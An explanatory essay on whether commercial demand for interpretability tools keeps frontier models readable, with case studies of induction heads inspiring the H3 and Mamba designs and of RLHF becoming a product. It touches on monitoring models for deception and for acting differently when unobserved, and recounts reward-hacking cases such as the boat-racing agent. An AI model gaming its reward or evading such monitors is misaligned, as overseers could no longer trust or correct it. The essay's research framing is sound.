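# Commercial demand for interpretability as a way to keep frontier AI models transparent

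## The argument and the conditions it depends on

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings or its written reasoning. Much of the interest in it comes from people worried about safety, who want to find faults that a model's outward behaviour would not reveal, such as a tendency to deceive its users. But interpretability could also be a product, because a company that uses a model needs to know why it made a mistake and how to prevent the next one, and may have to explain the model's decisions to a customer or a regulator. Some researchers argue that if readable models earn more than unreadable ones, developers will have a commercial reason to keep building them without being forced to. Others reply that the same tools would speed up AI progress in general, or that heavy commercial use would ruin them as a safety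 check.

A model counts as readable if people can follow its reasoning or internal workings with the tools available. Both the model and the tools therefore affect readability, and much of the argument depends on how much each contributes.

### What there is to read in a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop. The model converts text into numbers, multiplies and combines them in many layers, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers that no programmer chooses. During training, another program compares the model's predictions with real text, or scores its attempts at tasks, and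 adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can summarise a contract or write software.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares training a model to growing a plant. The grower chooses the soil and the trellis but does not design the structure that grows. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer wrote it, but nobody can explain in that way why a model chose one word over another in a financial summary. Training rewards good results and does nothing to favour internal structure that a person could follow.

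Researchers can still read a model's activations and, in many models, its written reasoning. Activations are the numbers a model computes inside its layers while processing an input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with each input, so they carry information about what the model is doing at that moment.

The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a concept or behaviour from them. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the idea with an imaginary model of three neurons, units that each hold one number. A researcher gives the model various inputs about cats, averages the activations and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those numbers define a direction in three-dimensional space, which the researcher hopes represents cats. To test a new input, the researcher measures how closely its activations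 align with that direction. Activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 match almost exactly (the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.99, and 1 would be perfect), while 0.1, 0.9 and 0 hardly match at all (0.10). Real probes work with thousands of neurons and usually learn from labelled examples with and without the concept. The final calculation is often just a weighted sum and a threshold, which takes very little computation compared with running the model, but a probe detects only what its builder thought to look for.

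A sparse autoencoder needs no such list of concepts in advance. It addresses an awkward fact about neural networks: most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things, because the model packs in more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active for any one input, and then to rebuild the original activations from those few. If *a* is the list of activations, *â* the rebuilt version and *f* the longer list of features, then in the standard form training minimises

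‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ |*fᵢ*|

The squared term penalises reconstruction errors, the sum penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

People can often label the resulting features. One of Amodei's examples stands for "genres of music that express discontent". He reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the list is far from complete. Researchers can sometimes trace how features activate one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to activate Austin. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This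 ability to intervene is a large part of the commercial appeal, since the owner of a faulty model wants to fix the fault as well as identify it.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Anyone who can see this chain of thought can follow how the model went about the task without special tools, although the text is not guaranteed to report everything that shaped the answer. A chain of thought is also easier to lose than activations, which every neural network has, because it exists only if developers build and train models to produce it. Developers could replace it with latent reasoning, which the forum post *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing* describes as the model feeding its activations back into itself without first turning them into words.

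### Why demand might keep models readable

The market argument starts from a pessimistic forecast. Developers choose between designs on performance and cost. If latent reasoning made models slightly better than written reasoning does, and readability earned nothing, developers would have no commercial reason to refuse the improvement, and latent reasoning would probably become the standard. Over many small design decisions like this, models would lose whatever readability they now have, even if no one set out to remove it.

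Proponents of this argument tentatively conclude that using interpretability to make models more capable might be good for safety on balance, because it would give developers a financial reason to choose designs that are easier to interpret. They also think the timing matters, because firms build up tools, skills and hardware around whichever design they adopt early, and a later alternative has to compete with all of it.

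Interpretability tools may improve the way software libraries for training neural networks did, through thousands of people using them, complaining about them and fixing small things, rather than through the one great scientific insight that many people expect. On this view, the aim is a package that everyone who trains a model has installed and regularly uses to look inside it. Some advocates would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years from now, developers could look into their models fairly easily and did so. The six months is an illustration, not an estimate. Whether researchers should publish such work at all is a separate dispute.

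Amodei made a version of this idea part of company strategy. In his April 2025 essay, he wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. He added that competitors who disliked this prospect should invest more in interpretability too. He had reason to expect buyers, because companies keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work when they cannot set firm limits on its errors, and the law requires explanations for mortgage decisions.

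Amodei's challenge to competitors is narrower than the forecast about design, however. Rivalry would put more money into studying models, but it would not necessarily change how companies build them. A firm could lead the field in interpretability tools while its own designs became less readable every year. Amodei also had a stake, since his company had made interpretability central from its founding and was investing in startups in the field.

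Both positions reflect a reluctance to rely on restraint. Amodei doubts that companies could slow down to address risk, even within democratic countries, because AI is so economically valuable. He compares fighting the market head-on to stopping a freight train with a toe. If he is right, the remaining option is to influence what gets built first.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

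That idea has a history outside AI. Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people have some power over how fast technologies develop and potentially over their order. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For nanotechnology, this would mean deploying defences before many independent powers could obtain offensive capabilities.

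*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for research funders, regulators and companies, with low-emission energy as the precedent. To use it, somebody has to anticipate what a technology will do and be able to change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the approach but kept its substance.

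Anders Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development* describes three ways for one technology to make another less dangerous. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture modifies a fossil-fuel power plant. Defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing how the risky technology basically works, and his example is the seat belt. Substitutes provide the same benefits with less risk, as clean energy does. Interpretability can play all three roles. A tool for repairing a faulty model is a safety technology, while a probe that monitors activations and raises an alarm is closer to a defensive technology. A readable model that replaces an opaque one is a substitute, and the market argument is mainly about substitutes.

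The history of solar power gives that argument some support. Sandberg cites a 20% fall in the price of solar modules for every doubling of the cumulative volume shipped. Sales made the panels cheaper, which led to more sales. Readable models might improve along a similar curve if people bought them in large numbers. But Sandberg also concludes from green technology that competition, shared visions and recognizing that something is important are rarely strong enough on their own.

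The comparison with solar power also fails in another respect, because solar panels do not improve coal plants, while interpretability is dual-use. A tool that shows a developer why a model fails may also show how to make it more powerful, so that the protective technology advances the capabilities it is supposed to catch up with. Bostrom classed developments as neutral for security if they advance offence and defence equally, unless a country regarded as responsible makes them. By that standard, commercial interpretability has to help safety more than it helps capabilities, and that difference is hard to foresee. Sandberg thinks the approach is less likely to work where effects are indirect or where a technology is general-purpose, since general-purpose technologies are unpredictable and often have both good and bad consequences. He does treat AI as a clear case for it, but he means accelerating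 safety methods over capability methods, which presupposes that researchers can tell the two apart.

### What has to be true

Commercial demand will keep models readable and make them safer only if five conditions hold. Buyers must pay for what interpretability tools do (value). The tools must work better on models designed to be readable (dependence). That advantage must exceed what the developer would gain from a less readable design (size). Buyers must pay to see the same things that overseers need to see (fit). Finally, the safety gained must outweigh the danger that comes with faster AI progress (net effect).

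The value condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because buyers have alternatives to interpretability. Goodfire's essay *On optimism for interpretability* points out that software engineers take it for granted that they can understand, edit and debug what they build, and that nobody can really do this with neural networks. Goodfire sells interpretability, but the need it describes is real. Buyers could also meet that need by testing the model more thoroughly, training it on better data or having another model check its work. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, describes the sceptical view that AI is an engineering discipline guided by concrete results, and that gathering evidence messily is for now more cost-effective than stopping to look for deeper theories. A customer who agrees will pay for whatever removes the fault, with or without an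 explanation. Research money that a company spends out of concern or for its reputation doesn't show that the condition holds either, because nobody has bought anything.

Even if the market for interpretability tools is large, the tools may not depend on models being transparent, and they differ greatly in how much they do. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is useless on a model that does not write one. A probe, however, may work about as well on a model that was not designed to be readable as on one that was, because both have activations.

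The argument also depends on how much performance or money a developer gives up by choosing a more readable design. *Black boxes for low stakes, interpretable AI for high stakes*, a forum post by a researcher working on tensor networks, a more interpretable architecture, mentions that the first thing people ask about it is "How good is it?" Researchers disagree about how large the loss is. Some expect it to last, because a model of a messy world will itself be messy, and a developer who insists on tidy models will have to give up some capabilities that messier models have. Others think people assume the trade-off too readily. Sparse models, in which most of the numbers are zero at any moment, can be both faster to run and easier to read. If readable designs turned out to involve no loss, or even a gain, developers would choose them without any incentive from the market for tools.

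If readability has a positive cost, the dependence and size conditions can be written as inequalities. Let *R* be the value of interpretability tools to a developer on a readable model, *O* their value on an opaque one, and *C* the cost of readability. Dependence requires that *R* > *O*, and size requires that *R* − *O* > *C*. The following figures are invented.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Readable design | Opaque design |
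| --- | --- | --- |
| Worth of the tools | 40 | 30 |
| Saving from the less readable design | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 40 | 55 |

In this example, the tools earn money on both designs, but they earn 10 million dollars more on the readable one, which gives the developer an incentive of that size to stay readable. The opaque design saves 25 million, so the developer chooses it and comes out 15 million ahead. The developer would choose the readable design only if the saving fell below 10 million or the tools did much worse on the opaque model. If the tools were worth only 10 million on the opaque model, the incentive to stay readable would be 30 million, which is more than the saving.

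Growth in the market may not be enough to keep the model readable either. If the worth of the tools tripled, to 120 and 90 million dollars, the incentive would reach 30 million, more than a saving of 25 million. But savings on computing costs tend to grow with the business. If the saving also tripled, to 75 million, the readable design would lose by 45 million instead of 15 million. The incentive also depends on who gets the money. If an outside company sold the tools and the developer received a fifth of their worth, through higher sales of its model, the developer's incentive to keep the model readable would shrink from 10 million dollars to 2 million.

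If *R* equals *O*, the incentive is zero whether the tools are worth 40 million dollars or 4 billion. Tools that work equally well on any model give developers no reason to keep models readable, so any saving, however small, is enough to make them choose an opaque design. The tools may still be valuable for safety, because they catch faults in whatever models companies build. But the interpretability industry could thrive while the reasoning of frontier models became harder to follow each year, and sales figures for the tools would not show this.

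Value, dependence and size determine what a company will do, and the company can in principle work them out from its own accounts. Whether anyone else benefits depends on fit and net effect, which company accounts don't record.

Fit is a problem because demand preserves only the kinds of readability that customers pay for. A bank wants to know which facts about an applicant led to a refusal. A software firm wants to know why an automated programmer deleted the wrong file. Someone overseeing a frontier model wants to know whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is not being checked, or pursues an aim that it never states. The same tool may work for all these questions, but this is not guaranteed. A customer who is content with a plausible explanation also has little reason to pay extra for a true one. Sandberg notes the more general problem that a protective technology can lose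 out to substitutes that appeal to buyers without reducing the risk.

The argument also depends on the net effect of interpretability research, which can improve capabilities as well as safety. Gains in what AI systems can do that result from safety research are called capability externalities. Under the market argument, these gains are intended, because they are what customers pay for. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who expects that a field successful enough to matter would start "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us". The improvements will come first if improving a model requires shallower knowledge than certifying it as safe. Advocates answer that progress would at least shift towards models that people understand better. Critics point out that people can assemble well-understood components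 into a system that nobody understands.

Commercial tools give overseers more time only if they bring forward reliable detection of dangerous behaviour by more than they bring forward models' ability to engage in it. If they brought detection forward by twelve months and the dangerous capability by six, overseers would gain six months; if the numbers were reversed, overseers would lose six months. Nobody can yet say what the real numbers are. Commercial use could also make the tools less reliable. Amodei wants interpretability to work as a held-out check, a test that training has not shaped the model to pass, and he warns against training production models on what the tools report. A company selling repaired models might be tempted to do that.

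## How induction heads were used to design faster models

In December 2022, researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published H3, a language model design that drew on a finding by Anthropic's interpretability team. Because the finding came from safety research and the design made models cheaper to run, H3 is an obvious candidate for a capability externality. It also helped start an argument about whether interpretability researchers should publish their work.

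### Completing a repeated pattern

Almost all large language models are transformers, which are built around an operation called attention. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, a component called an attention head scores the relevance of earlier tokens and adds up information from them in proportion to the scores. A large model has many heads in every layer, and training determines what each one responds to.

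Suppose a news story names a witness, Marta Okafor, and the word "Marta" appears again some paragraphs later. A model that never saw the name in training can still predict "Okafor", because two heads in different layers work together. The first copies information about each token into the activations of the next token, so the activations at "Okafor" include information about "Marta". When the model reaches the second "Marta", the other head, called the induction head, gives a high score to the position of "Okafor" and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. In general, if a text contains A followed by B, the two heads make B more likely when A appears again. They do this even with random tokens, so they cannot be relying on memorised phrases.

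*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, without any change to its weights. The team measured it by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. Across the 34 transformers they studied, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, however, the evidence was mostly correlational, and the team called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

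Later work has strengthened the evidence that somewhat larger models rely on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers disabled every induction head in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, then tested them on artificial sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out how the heads arise in a simplified two-layer transformer. They proved that training moves this model's parameters in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head.

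Olsson and colleagues, including Amodei, presented their research as a step towards finding safety problems inside models, and did not propose a better architecture.

### From a recall test to a new layer

Attention becomes expensive on long inputs because the model compares every token with all the earlier ones. With *n* tokens, the work grows roughly as *n*². State space models, an alternative that predates H3, avoid these comparisons by carrying forward a summary of fixed size, called the state. Leaving out a term that passes the input straight through, the calculation at position *i* is

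*xᵢ* = *A xᵢ₋₁* + *B uᵢ*  and  *yᵢ* = *C xᵢ*

where *u* is the input, *x* the state and *y* the output. Training sets the matrices *A*, *B* and *C*, which then stay the same at every position. That regularity lets a computer process a whole training text with a fast Fourier transform, in a number of steps that grows as *n* log *n*.

| Input length *n* | *n*² | *n* log₂ *n* | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
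| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | about 1.7 million | about 6,000 |

The ratios describe how the amount of computation grows, and actual running times differ much less. State space models still ran slower than transformers in 2022 because they used hardware inefficiently. They were also worse at language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022).

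Fu and colleagues used two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". They chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve variants of them accounts for most in-context learning. Two earlier state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token and to compare tokens at different places in the sequence.

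The H3 layer supplies both. It takes three projections of the input, *Q*, *K* and *V*, and computes

*Q* ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V* )

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. In the recall example, the "shift" state space model holds the most recent tokens, so at "2" it can signal that the previous token was "a". Multiplying that signal by *V* lets "2" into memory. The "diagonal" model then carries it to the end of the sequence, and the multiplication by *Q* releases it when the current token is "a". The shift model does much the same job as the first head in the induction pair, which records what came before each token.

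Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and compared their perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and lower is better. The scores on the artificial tasks come from separate two-layer models.

| Design | Induction task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
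| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer (attention only) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap between state space models and transformers, which is good evidence that recall had been a weakness of earlier state space models. But the two recall tasks were imperfect predictors of language modeling performance. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks, yet had better perplexity.

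H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 point, which Fu and colleagues made a headline finding. Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction task almost completely, beat the transformer by 0.8 points when it also had two attention layers. Attention can do the recall that the other layers cannot, so the special H3 layer was worth only 0.2 points in a hybrid, compared with 3.0 points without attention.

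Larger hybrids also outperformed transformers. At 2.7 billion parameters, the H3 hybrid had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it averaged 56.8% without worked examples, against 54.6% for GPT-Neo and 55.5% for OPT, another public transformer. Other groups had trained GPT-Neo and OPT, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens per second from prompts of 1,536 tokens, compared with 520 for a similar transformer.

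Interpretability was only partly responsible for the gains. The *n* log *n* scaling came from state space models, and much of the training speed came from FlashConv, an algorithm that Fu and colleagues wrote to run the Fourier transform efficiently on graphics chips. Associative recall was an older test, which they traced to a 2016 paper on a different kind of network. The induction heads paper gave them reason to believe that such tests mattered for language, and so gave them a target to design for.

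### Hyena, Mamba and the hybrids

Two months later, in *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised the H3 layer to allow any number of multiplications and more flexible filters. They based their design on recall and induction tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", which tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. They used these tasks to identify properties of attention that a replacement that needs less computation should keep, such as applying a different operation depending on the input. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation in training. It ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on inputs of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on inputs of 64,000.

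*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) kept the induction task but replaced the fixed update. Earlier state space models apply the same *A*, *B* and *C* to every token, whether it is a name or a filler word. Mamba calculates *B*, *C* and the size of each update step from the current token, so it can store the name and skip the filler. Gu and Dao made this change after considering why fixed models fail at induction and at selective copying, where a model must reproduce some scattered tokens and ignore the rest. Mamba solved the induction task on sequences of more than a million tokens. On ordinary language, its 3-billion-parameter version matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba models generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

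Mamba took part of its block design from H3 but replaced H3's central idea. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of this family of models, describes H3 as the last and most successful attempt to make a model respond to content while keeping the update fixed. The H3 layer therefore led its field for about a year, while the recall tests remained in use for longer.

*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) finds that better recall needs more memory, however the layers are designed, because a state of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information. The paper introduces BASED, which combines approximate attention over the whole text, which takes little compute, with exact attention over a short recent window. Developers can change the size of each part to choose how much memory to use for recall. With 1.3 billion parameters,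 BASED generated text 24 times as fast as a transformer with optimised attention.

Some much larger models use descendants of this work. Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in 2024, and Nvidia's Nemotron-H from 2025 combine Mamba-type layers with a smaller number of attention layers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish full architectures, so outsiders cannot tell whether their strongest models do the same. The link between the large hybrids and induction heads is fairly loose. The hybrids use Mamba's input-dependent update, and induction was one of two test tasks that motivated that update.

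### Other gains credited to interpretability

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts lists H3 and BASED among many improvements he thinks the field has already produced. He also cites register tokens, blank tokens that developers add to image-processing transformers. Researchers had noticed that these models stored information about the whole image in unimportant background patches, and the blank tokens gave them another place to store it.

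Another of his examples is attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive a large share of the attention although they mean little. Knowing about sinks helped researchers explain why some models broke down when a program deleted the oldest tokens to save memory, and prevent it by keeping the first few. In 2025, researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities compared ways of adding a learned gate to attention layers. A gate on each head's output improved the models and nearly eliminated the sinks.

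These gains depended on interpretability to different degrees. Register tokens depended on it most, since the fix followed directly from what researchers saw in the activations. A plot of attention scores is enough to reveal a sink. The gating work was largely ordinary engineering. Researchers trained and compared many variants, and the sinks helped explain why the best one worked. None of the three required anyone to trace a circuit like the induction pair. Potts accepts that studies of attention may be "free-form, ad hoc analyses", but he still counts them as interpretability. On that broad definition, the field is responsible for more commercial value and also for more capability externalities.

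### Whether to publish

Partly because H3 worried some AI safety researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote in 2023 about when to publish interpretability findings. They proposed comparing how easily a finding advances alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) with how easily it advances capabilities. Researchers would publish work widely if it had little potential to advance capabilities, and would first show riskier work to a few trusted people and organisations. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a handful of decisions would have most of the impact, so five harmless minor papers would be weak evidence that a major one was safe to publish. They also suspected that interpretability had contributed little to capabilities mainly because it was not yet good enough to contribute much to anything.

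Their test probably would not have stopped the induction heads paper. The paper explained something transformers already did, and the people who used its findings to design an architecture worked elsewhere and published nine months later.

Soares would keep more of the research closed. In his 2023 post *Request*, he asked people to stop deliberately pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He suggested that they study how current systems work, preferably in a network across organisations whose members share findings freely with one another but promise not to use them to advance the frontier before they understand what they are doing. Soares admitted that secrecy hinders research, and thought it more urgent to close off direct capabilities work. His request did not cover safety researchers who sometimes advance capabilities as a side effect.

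One commenter on that post argued that successful interpretability tools would also work as debugging tools, which speed up progress in other engineering fields. Another asked for one major advance that transparency research had decisively influenced, and said that such research had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". The second commenter was probably Dan H, who made nearly the same claim in another discussion and is probably the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He wanted researchers to settle the question by measurement. If a method improves a safety score without changing general performance, that is evidence that it helps safety in particular.

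Someone answered him with Hyena as a counterexample. The Hyena paper cites interpretability research as a basis for its tasks, which is enough to refute a literal reading of "zero". It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about decisive influence on the best models, because the Hyena language models had well under a billion parameters. The large Mamba hybrids make even that claim harder to defend, although other researchers might have found the same update without induction heads.

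Chan doubted that H3 should change many minds. As far as he knew, no gain credited to interpretability had persisted in larger models. He linked this to the "bitter lesson" in AI research, that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs built on human insight. But he added that successes are so rare that each case is weak evidence, and that a single one could have a very large effect. Potts disputes applying the lesson here, because a design informed by interpretability need not be elaborate. He points to position encodings, which give a transformer the position of each token. Researchers studied the weaknesses of the early versions and found simpler ones to scale up, which helped make very long inputs possible.

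Neel Nanda, a co-author of the induction heads paper, firmly favoured publishing. He thought the benefits of a thriving academic field outweighed the capability gains it might produce, and that newcomers worried far too much about doing harm. But he gave induction heads as an example of the direct effect on capabilities that did concern him. He suggested asking whether a result would help someone improve models without adding to anyone's understanding of them. He also thought researchers should usually avoid projects that would be harmful to publish.

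### More people on one side

Publishing a dual-use finding can help safety more than capabilities, even if far more people work on capabilities and their problems are easier. One argument against publishing any such finding uses those two premises to conclude that capabilities researchers will get most of the benefit, which does not follow. Suppose dangerous capabilities are five years away and reliable detection is ten, and a finding shortens both by 1%. The capabilities arrive 0.6 months sooner and the detection 1.2 months sooner, so overseers gain about 18 days, however many people work on each side.

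The number of people in the field can still raise or lower those percentages. A larger field has more people who might notice a use for the finding. But it also has more ideas already, so one more adds less, and someone there would probably have had it anyway. As a rough starting point, one participant in the wider debate guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored capability externalities altogether, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, so the effect could be small.

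The induction heads case gives pessimists a better argument than headcount does. To design H3, Fu and colleagues needed to know that recall mattered and that state space models were bad at it, but not how a large transformer uses its induction heads or what else those heads do. Someone checking a model for deception would need that deeper knowledge, and it is hard to name a safety method that came out of the induction heads paper as directly as H3 did.

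The case is also weak evidence for the value condition. Faster models are worth a great deal, but Anthropic published its finding for free, so H3's designers had nothing to buy. American public research agencies and many corporate sponsors supported their work, and Together Computer provided some of the computing power. Once the designers had the idea, they had no more use for an interpretability tool and no reason to prefer a readable model. If anything, H3's design moved away from what interpretability researchers had learned to read, because an attention head's scores show which earlier tokens it drew on, while a state space layer blends those tokens into a running summary.

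The capability gain is traceable, but it was mainly more efficient processing and longer inputs, and it owed much to work outside interpretability. The safety gain is harder to find, so the net direct effect looks slightly negative. The paper may also have drawn people into interpretability who later made models safer. If that effect were large enough, it would make the net effect positive, but nobody has measured it.

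## How training from human feedback became a product

Training from human feedback is a closer precedent for the market argument than H3, because companies adopted the method itself, whereas H3's designers took an idea from safety research and then had no further use for the research. Researchers developed human feedback training largely to make AI systems do what people intend, and within a few years it was a standard step in building commercial chatbots, although no law required it.

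### From comparisons to a training score

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A badly chosen score can teach the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a blog post from December 2016, describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. For a task like writing a good summary, nobody can write down a formula for the score.

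In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the reward formula with people's judgments. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Amodei, then at OpenAI. They showed non-experts pairs of short clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices and then scored the agent in people's place. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach the agent complex new behaviours.

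The same steps work for a language model, with pairs of answers in place of clips. The reward model gives each answer a score. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If one answer leads by 1 point, the model predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points raises that to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

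Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model moves too far from where it started, because optimizing too hard for the score can ruin the model. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), retells Paul Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt was.

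### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Christiano did not expect the simple version of RLHF to be enough, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers would start on the fixes. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human judgments were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in what would go wrong later. His first attempt with a language model, in mid-2017, did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger OpenAI team under Geoffrey Irving completed its first project on language in 2019, and others then began applying the method to the company's products.

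*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of models. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which it had trained to predict text, and fine-tuned it using prompts that people had submitted to earlier versions of InstructGPT. The architecture stayed the same. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model is also far cheaper to run, so the result mattered commercially as well as for alignment.

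The experiment, however, measured whether people liked the answers. Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?* reports that two hired raters picked the same answer only about 73% of the time, and that the reward model predicted people's choices correctly about 70% of the time. The reward model could therefore predict a rater's choice nearly as well as another rater could, but it could also copy people's biases, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that agree with them.

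OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Users could easily get earlier chatbots, such as Microsoft's Tay, to say terrible things, but RLHF made this much harder with ChatGPT. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) writes in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that newspapers would still be treating AI as a minor story for the inside pages if ChatGPT had been as badly behaved as Tay.

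### Was it good for safety?

Christiano published his assessment on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. He still thought the work on RLHF had been worth doing, because researchers could learn more by building a basic solution and watching it fail than by arguing about how it would fail, and because more ambitious proposals needed the same technical ingredients. He thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue then, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it by the time it mattered more. He also argued that slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful would backfire, because people would underestimate what it could do and progress would be more abrupt when they found out.

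In a footnote he added much later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

In the comments under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano argued at length with a critic he calls Oliver. Oliver did not understand how anyone could call RLHF unimportant right after ChatGPT, since he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He credited ChatGPT with the equivalent of $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed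 how good language models had become. He expected that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Oliver and Christiano came closer to agreement once they had settled what to count. Oliver estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would increase it by 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that range. They still disagreed about how much time the increase represented, partly because Oliver thought this money would go more directly into building very general AI than most investment did.

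| Who estimated | What sped AI up | By how much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Oliver | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

RLHF's half share would be at least 4 to 8 weeks by Oliver's figures. Christiano's figures imply much less, because he thought ChatGPT would have succeeded without RLHF. All of these numbers are estimates. Oliver raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when UBS published its estimate of how many users ChatGPT had.

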